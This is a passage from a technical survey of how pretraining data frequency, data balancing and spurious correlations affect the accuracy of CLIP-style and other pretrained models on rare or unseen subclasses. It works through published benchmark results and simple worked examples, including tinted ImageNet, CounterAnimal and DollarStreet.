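The table also allows a rough check of the log-linear formula. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, so with b at about 6, the formula predicts a gain of about 4 points for both groups and no change in the gap. Common classes gained 2.9 points and rare ones 5.9, so the gap narrowed by 3 points, but most of it remains.

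This pattern seems to continue in much larger datasets. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on many common benchmarks levelled off at 100 billion examples, while tasks that test cultural diversity gained more. They attribute these larger gains to better coverage of rare concepts.

### Why uneven data harm CLIP less than a supervised classifier

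*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. The rank correlation between how often an ImageNet class occurs in the pretraining data and how accurately a model recognises it was weaker for CLIP than for supervised classifiers, and it weakened further as the data grew.

Their explanation starts from the set of answers that a model chooses between during training. For an image of class y, where s_c is the score for class c and V is the set of candidates, the loss is:

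L = −log [ exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c) ], summed over c in V

Each training step raises the score of y and lowers the scores of the other candidates in V. V always contains every class in supervised training, but only the captions in the current batch in CLIP's training. In one dataset that Wen and colleagues used, a batch of 1,024 pairs covered only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. A batch of web data covers a far smaller share of all concepts.

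Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a night snake. A supervised classifier trains on about 100,000 other images for every night snake, and each of them slightly lowers the score for "night snake". In CLIP's training, other images lower the score for the caption "night snake" only when they are in the same batch as that caption. With batches of 1,024, that is about 1,023 images for each night snake. This comparison is rough because the reductions vary in size and all captions share one text network.

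Wen and colleagues tested the idea by having supervised classifiers choose from a random subset of the classes at each training step. With about 100 classes in the subset, the classifiers' bias towards frequent classes fell to around the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that stated only the class name. More descriptive captions and more varied images reduced CLIP's bias further.

CLIP can also do well on very rare classes. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matches in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset scored at least 50% on 12 of them. But its accuracy was 6% on curly-coated retrievers, which had one match. The counts were based only on captions and may have missed some pictures.

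Their findings don't really conflict with those of Udandarao and colleagues, because a trend can be clear in averages and still predict any one class's accuracy poorly. Suppose accuracy rises by 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency, the standard deviation of log₁₀ frequency is 1, and everything else that affects a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation between log frequency and accuracy is then 6/√(6² + 25²) = 0.23. Averaging over many classes at each frequency removes most of the other variation and leaves a nearly straight line.

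Wen and colleagues also found that rare classes had lower accuracy on average, even with CLIP models trained on billions of image-text pairs. Accuracy still correlated with frequency on datasets of bird species, flower species and satellite images. The species datasets are closer to the subclass problem than ImageNet as a whole, so these results weaken the case that large-scale pretraining closes the gaps.

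### Is frequency the cause?

Common things may also be easier to recognise. Udandarao and colleagues' list of rare concepts includes the Airbus A300B4 and A310, similar airliners that would be hard to tell apart however many pictures a model had trained on. Wen and colleagues point out that some ImageNet classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are so ambiguous that no amount of data would remove the errors.

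In one control experiment, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's test images from a set of 200 million, and accuracy still rose with frequency. Near-copies of the test images are therefore unlikely to explain the trend, but this experiment doesn't control for how hard a subclass such as the A310 is to recognize. In a second experiment, the trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a deliberately different distribution of concepts. This is better evidence that frequency itself raises accuracy, unless the easy concepts were again the more common ones.

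A direct test has to change how often a class appears while keeping the class the same. Wen and colleagues did this with Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet photographs, cutting the rarest classes to one image each or to none. CLIP models trained from scratch then failed on those classes. This shows that removing nearly all examples of a class lowers accuracy on it, as Shen and colleagues' pretraining experiments on Living-17 also suggest, but it doesn't establish that going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 raises accuracy by 6 points.

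Wen and colleagues also partly reversed the failure without adding images. Accuracy on the missing classes improved greatly when they used a frozen text network from a CLIP model trained on far more data. A supervised classifier with the same text vectors improved only slightly until they also gave it random subsets of the classes during training. Knowing what a class name means can evidently make up for some missing images, although the text network learned this from captions paired with images.

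Later work suggests that combinations matter as well as single concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on objects that had appeared separately in pretraining but never together, and found that their separate frequencies predicted its accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used synthetic images that each combined an ImageNet class with something else. Its measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two concepts a and b occur together with how often they would by chance:

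PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.99 and differed by 18 points between usual and unusual combinations. Many examples of polar bears on ice may therefore be less help in recognizing a polar bear in an unusual place. The correlation must be based on average accuracy over groups of images, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

### Balancing the data

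If collecting more of the same web leaves the proportions alone, developers can change them by discarding some of the common material. MetaCLIP, the model from *Demystifying CLIP Data*, uses a cap. For a search term with n matches and a cap of t, the probability of keeping each match is:

p_keep = min(1, t/n)

With t = 20,000, a term with 2 million matches keeps about 20,000 of them, and a term with 2,000 keeps them all. The ratio between the two falls from 1,000 to 10. If b is 6, the expected gap falls from 18 points to 6. But the rare subclass still has only 2,000 examples, so under the formula the gap shrinks only because accuracy on the common subclass drops. In practice, balancing can also improve accuracy on rare subclasses, because they make up a larger share of a fixed amount of training.

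Capping the number of matches per search term doesn't balance concepts perfectly. Parashar and colleagues note that "sneaker" and "running shoes" are separate terms, so the same kind of shoe has two caps, and that pictures found under "keyboard" often also show a mouse. A cap also can't add matches for rare terms, and more than half of MetaCLIP's terms had fewer than 50.

Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of their rarest concepts, with 130,000 images. Their results for CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 architecture give some idea of how different datasets compare:

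| Pretraining data | ImageNet (%) | Rare concepts (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30 |
| LAION-400M | 72.7 | 46.6 | 26 |
| LAION-2B | 75.3 | 51.0 | 24 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 76.2 | 52.8 | 23 |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 79.2 | 57.5 | 22 |
| DataComp | 79.2 | 63.0 | 16 |

Balancing can't fully explain why MetaCLIP does better than LAION at 400 million pairs, because OpenAI also capped each search term at 20,000 pairs, and its model has the largest difference in the table. DataComp, a filtered collection, matches the full MetaCLIP collection on ImageNet and beats it by 5.6 points on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues chose the rare concepts by their counts in LAION-400M, so some of these concepts may be more common in other datasets.

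The smallest drop among the 40 models they tested was about 12 points, for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection. They report drops of up to 20 points in the text, but their full results include one of 37. The two test sets also contain different classes, so part of every drop may be due to the classes' difficulty instead of their rarity.

*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) provides a more controlled comparison, using small models trained on halves of CC-3M. ImageNet accuracy was 11.5% with an unbalanced half, 12.9% with MetaCLIP's method and 13.4% with a method that discards pairs made up of frequent words. The full dataset gave 17.4%. At this scale, balancing improved accuracy for a fixed number of images, but discarding half the dataset still lowered it overall. These figures are averages over all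 classes, so they don't show which classes gained.

Newer methods mostly change what they count. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) compares each image with a list of concept names, assigns it the closest ones, and samples images in inverse proportion to how common their concepts are. This can recognise a polar bear in an image even if the caption doesn't mention one. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) groups images by appearance and emphasises the smallest groups. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) extends balancing to the 60% of the web that isn't in English, for which no such method existed.

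*MicroCLIP* (2026) applies MetaCLIP's rule to microscope images, capping each combination of cell structure and cell line at 5,000 images. It also adds rotated and reflected copies of images from rare combinations. These copies raise the count without adding new specimens, so they probably help less than the same number of new images.

Filtering pretraining data for quality can make it less balanced. Wang and colleagues found that using CLIP to discard poorly matched image-text pairs, a common way to improve benchmark scores, may reduce the cultural diversity of the data. A filter that recognises rare subclasses poorly will presumably tend to discard images of them.

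### Models trained without captions, and models trained on species

A model trained only on images doesn't have to learn rare names, but it can still be less accurate on subclasses that rarely appear in those images. The leading example is *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a network of 7 billion parameters trained on a large, automatically curated collection of web images, with some ImageNet photographs mixed in. A linear probe on its features reached 89.8% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, which covers 10,000 species, compared with 87.0% for the best caption-trained model, a 22% reduction in errors.

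The probe trains on labelled examples of every species, so this result concerns the quality of the features, not accuracy on unseen subclasses. It shows that captions aren't necessary for telling thousands of similar subclasses apart. The models differ in size and data, so DINOv3's lead may not be due to the lack of captions.

Training without captions doesn't remove the problem of uneven data. When Wen and colleagues trained the original DINO on an unbalanced set of web images, it did worse on 11 of 12 later tasks than a version trained on ImageNet. DINO sorts images into groups that it learns during training, and Wen and colleagues suspected that common kinds of image were taking up too many of these groups. Using a random 16,384 of the 65,536 groups at each step recovered much of the lost accuracy, while permanently reducing the number of groups to 16,384 worked much less well.

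Another approach is to collect data for one field. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) introduced TreeOfLife-200M, a dataset of about 200 million images of organisms, and trained a CLIP-style model on it with labels that give each species' place in the biological hierarchy. The model achieved the best accuracy of its time on species classification. Although the labels contained no information about ecology or variation within a species, the model's features placed species with similar ecology near one another and preserved differences within a species.

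Hierarchical labels could help with unseen subclasses because they always name the family and order, whereas a web caption of a gibbon may never call it an ape. A species with few pictures therefore shares most of its label with relatives that have more. The benefit depends on the task using the same hierarchy, and biological taxonomy doesn't cover classes such as "footwear" or "tool".

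## Rare and biased subclasses that pretraining does not fix

A classifier can also fail on a subclass that its labelled data do include. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and a common task is to predict whether the person is blond. 24% of the women are blond, but only 2% of the men. Yang and colleagues list 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group. A model that predicts hair colour partly from signs of a person's sex can misclassify most blond men even if it classifies most people correctly.

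When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was hardly better than models trained from scratch would reach at the same average accuracy, even though CLIP's pretraining data must contain many blond men.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this result by dividing distribution shifts into two kinds. A shift is in-support if any input that can occur in deployment could reasonably have come from the training distribution. Suppose that 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that these proportions reverse in deployment. This shift is in-support because the training set already had some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A shift is out-of-support if it includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, such as photographs taken at night when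 all the training photographs show daylight.

Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input, but doesn't correct biases in the labelled data. It comes from a theorem about logistic regression. The classifier gives an input x the score wᵀx, the label y is 1 or −1, and training minimises this loss:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx))

Its gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

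∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + exp(y wᵀx))

Gradient descent therefore never changes w in a direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. (The same fact lies behind Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion.) Let W be the space that the training inputs span. Within W, the loss has a single minimum, w\*, which depends only on the data. If training starts from weights w_init and P⊥ denotes projection onto the directions orthogonal to W, the final weights are:

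ŵ = w\* + P⊥w_init

The second term adds nothing to the score of any input inside W. Pretraining changes only w_init here, so it can affect predictions only for inputs that lie at least partly outside W.

A two-dimensional example shows both cases. Let x₁ be 1 for a bird on water and −1 for a bird on land, and let y = 1 mean "waterbird". Four of the eight training photographs show birds on water, and three of those birds are waterbirds. The other four show birds on land, and three of those are landbirds. The second feature, x₂, is 1 if webbed feet are visible, but no training photograph shows the feet, so x₂ is 0 in all eight.

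The loss is lowest when 1/(1 + exp(−w₁)) = 3/4, so training always ends at w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10, while w₂ keeps its starting value. A classifier that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1.10, 0). If pretraining has already linked webbed feet to waterbirds and the starting weights are (0.3, 2), training ends at (1.10, 2).

- Suppose the proportions reverse, so that three of every four birds on water are landbirds. Both classifiers still label every bird on water a waterbird, and the accuracy of both falls from 75% to 25%. This shift is in-support, and pretraining makes no difference.
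- Now suppose a duck stands on land with its feet in view, so the input is (−1, 1). The classifier trained from scratch gives it a score of −1.10 and labels it a landbird. The pretrained one gives −1.10 + 2 = 0.90 and gets it right.

The pretrained classifier is still biased. The land background lowers the duck's score by 1.10, as before, but the webbed feet happen to raise it by more. If the starting weight for webbed feet were 1, the score would be −0.10 and the classifier would again label the duck a "landbird".

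The theorem assumes fixed features and a loss that has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Deep networks change their features during fine-tuning and often fit all their training data, so the theorem only suggests that the rule holds for them.

### Tints, flips and sketches

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch with 55 pretrained ones. On ImageNet-V2, the pretrained models had almost no effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the same models had substantial effective robustness. This difference would make sense if pretraining helps only with inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, since ImageNet-V2 contains little that is new, while sketches are new to a model fine-tuned on photographs.

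To test the rule directly, they altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Kind | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | In-support | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | In-support | Half of the classes supply only 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | Close to zero |
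| New tint | Out-of-support | No tint | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The baseline was a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch, and the pretrained models were CLIP and another network of the same design. Fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning helped on Living-17 but not on the in-support shifts. The tint experiments are strong evidence because both used the same kind of tint. Pretraining helped when the tint was unfamiliar, but not when it was a misleading clue to the label.

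The result depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. When CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier and was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for a short time, it kept substantial effective robustness even with the misleading tint, but it was less accurate on both test sets. A zero-shot model hasn't learned the bias in the labelled data, which is also why averaging its weights with those of a fine-tuned model can help.

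Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each shifted test set in two. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images (ref) from the shifted ones (shift), and used its output to estimate how much more likely each image x was under one distribution than under the other:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [P(ref | x) / P(shift | x)] × [P(shift) / P(ref)]

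An image counted as in-support if this ratio was at least 0.2. For sketches, given the sizes of the two sets, this means the image had at least about a 28% probability of coming from ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had far higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The difference shrank but remained after reweighting to make the two parts equally difficult.

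This evidence is weaker than that from the tint experiments. Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so a single model's accuracy on those 162 has a standard error of up to 4 points. The splitting method labeled 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images out-of-support, yet pretraining barely helped on them either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that those images are harder rather than unfamiliar. If so, the method can misclassify slight differences between collections as new kinds of input, and pretraining won't necessarily help with images it labels out-of-support.

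### Where unseen subclasses fit

Most subpopulation shifts are in-support, because they change only how often each subclass occurs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make an exception for unseen subclasses, as in BREEDS. A polar bear is out-of-support for a classifier trained on black bears and sloth bears, so under the rule pretraining can help, as it did on Living-17. If the training set had a few polar bears and the classifier encountered many more in deployment, the shift would be in-support, and the rule predicts that pretraining would provide little effective robustness.

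A missing subclass and a biased dataset can also cause an error together. If the labelled data has no polar bears and its only white animals are wolves, a model may classify a polar bear as a wolf. Pretraining may supply other features that identify the polar bear, but as with the duck on land, they have to outweigh the misleading feature, which here is its white colour.

The boundary between the two kinds of shift is unclear when a subclass is present but very rare. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the share of training images with a class-specific tint and found that pretraining brought almost no effective robustness until that share reached 90%, where it brought some. They suggest that so few randomly tinted images remained that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models extrapolated better from those few. The remaining tenth of ImageNet's training set is still about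 128,000 images.

The logistic regression model also suggests that the influence of the starting weights fades gradually during training. It fades slowly in directions where the training inputs vary little, because the loss has low curvature there. Near the minimum, each step of gradient descent removes a fraction ηλ of the remaining error in a given direction, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. With ηλ = 0.001, about 37% of the error in the starting weights remains after 1,000 steps, but almost none after 10,000. The starting weights can therefore matter for a rare subclass when training time is limited, even though they wouldn't if training continued forever.

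### Repairing the labelled data

If pretraining and rebalancing correct different failures, using both should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the FMoW satellite images, training on images from 2002–2012 and measuring accuracy in the worst region on images from 2016–2017. To do well, a model must be accurate on later years and in regions with few training images. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and also applied Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer with equal total weight on each region.

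Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. Miller and colleagues had found no benefit from ImageNet pretraining on the same satellite collection, so the gain from pretraining here may depend on CLIP or on how it was fine-tuned.

In the CelebA experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to give each woman the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes to the hair. In the combined set of original and edited pictures, age, hairstyle and other traits did not predict hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave high accuracy and greater robustness than fine-tuning on all of CelebA. The set contained no men, but the pretrained model extrapolated to men better than models trained from scratch did.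 A simpler set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though less well.

The experiment involved more work than training on 64 images, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. CLIP also started as a zero-shot classifier, which already did fairly well on CelebA's worst group in Zhang and Ré's tests. Part of the advantage may be that CLIP learns fewer false associations from 64 unbiased images.

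Rebalancing doesn't help with every kind of subclass problem. Yang and colleagues split networks into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and trained each part either normally or with equal weight on each group (on each class, if the groups were unknown). The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy from rebalancing one part, in percentage points:

| Main problem in the dataset | Rebalanced features | Rebalanced classifier |
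|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With a spurious correlation, ordinary training evidently learns usable features but weights them badly, so training a new last layer can correct much of the error. With a rare attribute, only better features helped, and only slightly. On Living-17, a dataset with unseen attributes, ordinary training reached 27.7% worst-group accuracy and the best of 20 methods 33.1%. Pretraining can therefore help most with unseen subclasses.

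Developers often don't know which groups to protect. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class can substitute for group labels for deciding when to stop training. Stopping where worst-class accuracy was highest made worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points lower than choosing with full knowledge of the groups. Choosing by overall accuracy made it 15.0 points lower.

They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. To see why, suppose that 20 of 1,000 men are blond, and that a classifier recognises 18 of them but also labels 5% of the other men blond. It is at least 90% accurate on both blond and non-blond men, but only 18 of the 67 men it labels blond are blond, a precision of 27%.

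### Learning from a few counterexamples

The main evidence against the rule comes from language models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines two tasks in which shared words can be misleading. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and sentences with nearly the same words usually do follow. The HANS test set includes many exceptions. For example, if the actors who advised the manager saw the tourists, it doesn't follow that the manager saw the tourists. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the PAWS test set contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order.

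| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS from chance to as much as 77.1%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text, did better than BERT. Pretraining made little difference on PAWS. MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 that resemble the exceptions in HANS. When Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of these pairs, the accuracy of most pretrained models on HANS fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a comparable drop.

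They concluded that pretrained models learn well from a few counterexamples but don't extrapolate to patterns that are missing altogether. PAWS seems to need more counterexamples than QQP provides. Even when they trained directly on nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, whereas with the same number of HANS pairs it quickly reached 100%. Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

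Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that this finding is consistent with the rule, though it seems to be the reverse because pretraining helped with rare training examples and not with new patterns. With so few counterexamples, the shift is close to out-of-support, and pretraining helps the model extrapolate from them, as it did in the 90% tint experiment. It doesn't remove the bias, so the benefit is limited.

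The reply is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to test, because any gain on a rare group could count as extrapolation. Rarity alone also doesn't determine whether pretraining helps. Blond men are under 1% of CelebA, a much smaller share than the randomly tinted images in the 90% experiment, yet fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA produced very little effective robustness. How easily a model can learn the exception probably matters too, as the difference between HANS and PAWS suggests.

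Image studies have also reported high worst-group accuracy from well-chosen pretrained models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, fine-tuned seven pretrained models on Waterbirds with several training methods. With standard data augmentation, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes scored 76.3% on the worst group. The same design pretrained on about 22,000 classes scored 88.5%, and methods that also used group labels raised this to 92.6%. The larger pretraining set improved a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.9%.

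However, even their standard training gave every group the same number of images in each batch. This corrects much of the imbalance, so these scores don't measure the effect of pretraining alone. On the FMoW satellite images, where they didn't rebalance the batches, all seven models scored between 34.5% and 39.1% in the worst region after standard training.

Two other comparisons favour larger pretraining sets. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared vision transformers with convolutional networks on three benchmarks and found the transformers more robust if pretrained on enough data. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when they moved from the thousand-class ImageNet to its larger version, and again with a still larger collection.

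These gains in worst-group accuracy can occur with zero effective robustness, meaning that the pretrained model does no better on the worst group than its average accuracy predicts. Suppose a model trained from scratch scores 90% on average and 60% on the worst group, and the line relating the two accuracies has a slope of 1 on probit axes. A pretrained model that averages 95% would then score 73% on the worst group while staying on the line. That is still an improvement for someone who only wants fewer errors on the worst group, such as blond men.

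### Biases that come from pretraining

Pretraining can also introduce bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hadi Salman and colleagues, who pretrained a network on ImageNet and then trained it on CIFAR-10. Only ImageNet has a class for tennis balls. Adding a tennis ball to a picture strongly affected the pretrained network's predictions, but had little effect on those of a network trained from scratch.

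For CLIP, the best-known test is CounterAnimal, from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation site iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they then picked the background on which one CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst. That model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of polar bears on grass. The table gives zero-shot accuracy over all 45 animals for other CLIP models:

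| Image network | Pretraining data | Usual background (%) | Unusual background (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
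| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Five times as much LAION data reduced the drop in accuracy from usual to unusual backgrounds by less than 2 points. Larger networks and the filtered collections, DataComp and DFN, reduced it much more. For the ViT-bigG, higher general accuracy accounts for more than half of the reduction. On a line with slope 1 through the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, a model with the ViT-bigG's 87.6% on usual backgrounds would score 73.1% on unusual ones. The ViT-bigG scored 77.0%, so its effective robustness is about 4 points.

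Wang and colleagues also found that these backgrounds affected ImageNet-trained models less than they affected CLIP. But they had selected the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, which puts all similar models at a disadvantage. ImageNet-A consists of images that an ImageNet-trained model misclassified, so it is biased against that kind of model instead. Neither test set can show which kind of model is more robust in general.

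CLIP can also pick up ImageNet's biases from labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy fell on images without the usual misleading cues. It found that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after a linear classifier was trained on its frozen features using ImageNet. Each class's accuracy drop correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models, so switching models will often leave the same classes weak.

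It is less clear how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with the background masked out. For two large models trained on filtered data, the drops of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed.

*Concept Regions Matter* examined which part of the picture led to each error. Its method groups the patches of an image into regions, hides one region at a time from CLIP, and records how far the similarity to the predicted class name falls. An error counts as background-driven if the important regions mostly overlap the background. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the images with usual backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% and 3.4% of the images in the two groups, which explains only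 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. Confusion between similar animals was far more common.

The method probably undercounts the influence of the background. If CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear, the important region may well be the bear, even if CLIP would have labeled the same bear correctly on snow.

COVAR, the benchmark introduced in the same paper, changes the background directly. It takes 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and uses an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings. The ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, though a few classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. Unnatural edits may account for some of the drop. The next table shows results on these images for several models. The last column multiplies the error rate by the share in the column before it to give background-driven errors as a share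 of all images.

| Image network | Pretraining data | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Share of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
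| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP 2, SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 |

Among the LAION-2B models, size made almost no difference to background-driven errors. Filtered data slightly reduced these errors for ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, but the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp relied on the background more than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 did, so the evidence that filtering helps is weaker here than on CounterAnimal. SigLIP 2, the newest model family in the table, had the highest accuracy but also the second-highest rate of background-driven errors. Shrinking the object roughly doubled the background's share of errors for most models, and that share reached 30% to 36% for the four largest CLIP networks trained on LAION-2B or DataComp-1B.

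*From What to How* (2025), however, found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from distractors such as misleading visual cues, text in the picture and ambiguous names like "crane". It traced CLIP's confident predictions to components inside the network and found more than 220 failures, including ones caused by these distractors. Compared with linear classifiers, CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues but considerably worse with ambiguous names and text in the picture.

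## Gaps across regions, incomes and patients

Objects with the same label can look different depending on where people live and how much they earn. A stove is a gas cooker in some homes and an open fire in others, and a classifier trained mostly on gas cookers may not recognize the open fire. Nobody designed these subclasses for a benchmark, so they are a good test of the findings so far. But they are harder to study, because groups can differ in how objects are photographed and labeled, as well as in the objects themselves.

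### Household objects around the world

The usual tests use two collections of photographs. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries in 96 classes, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six world regions in 40 classes. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on both, from small networks trained on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on two billion image-text pairs.

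For each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, models gained an average of 1.4 points on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, but only 0.5 on DollarStreet. All models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on pictures from Africa. On DollarStreet, the gap between the two regions averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the figures were 5.0 and 6.5. Larger models and models trained on larger datasets tended to have wider gaps on DollarStreet, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend.

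Richards and colleagues also report that the DollarStreet gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. Ordinary improvement would produce some of this widening. Suppose accuracy in Africa stays 0.5 below accuracy in Europe on the probit scale. A weak model with 10% accuracy in Europe would then score about 4% in Africa, and a better one with 40% in Europe would score about 23%. The gap grows from 6 points to 17 even though both models are on the same line relating accuracy in the two regions.

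The labels are a more serious problem. An ImageNet classifier can only output ImageNet's thousand class names, so each DollarStreet class needs an ImageNet equivalent, and many fit badly. "Toys" became "toyshop", "medication" became "medicine cabinet", and "washing clothes/cleaning" became "washing machine". A photo of someone washing clothes in a basin would count as an error unless the model predicted "washing machine". Such mappings probably lower accuracy most for poorer households. The CLIP models used DollarStreet's own class names, so the ResNets and CLIP were compared using different sets of labels.

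When Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training images, average accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. On GeoDE, which wasn't used in the retraining, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. As in the last-layer experiment on BREEDS, the features supported a much better classifier than the original. But the new layer also replaced the poor label mapping, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning what objects look like in other regions.

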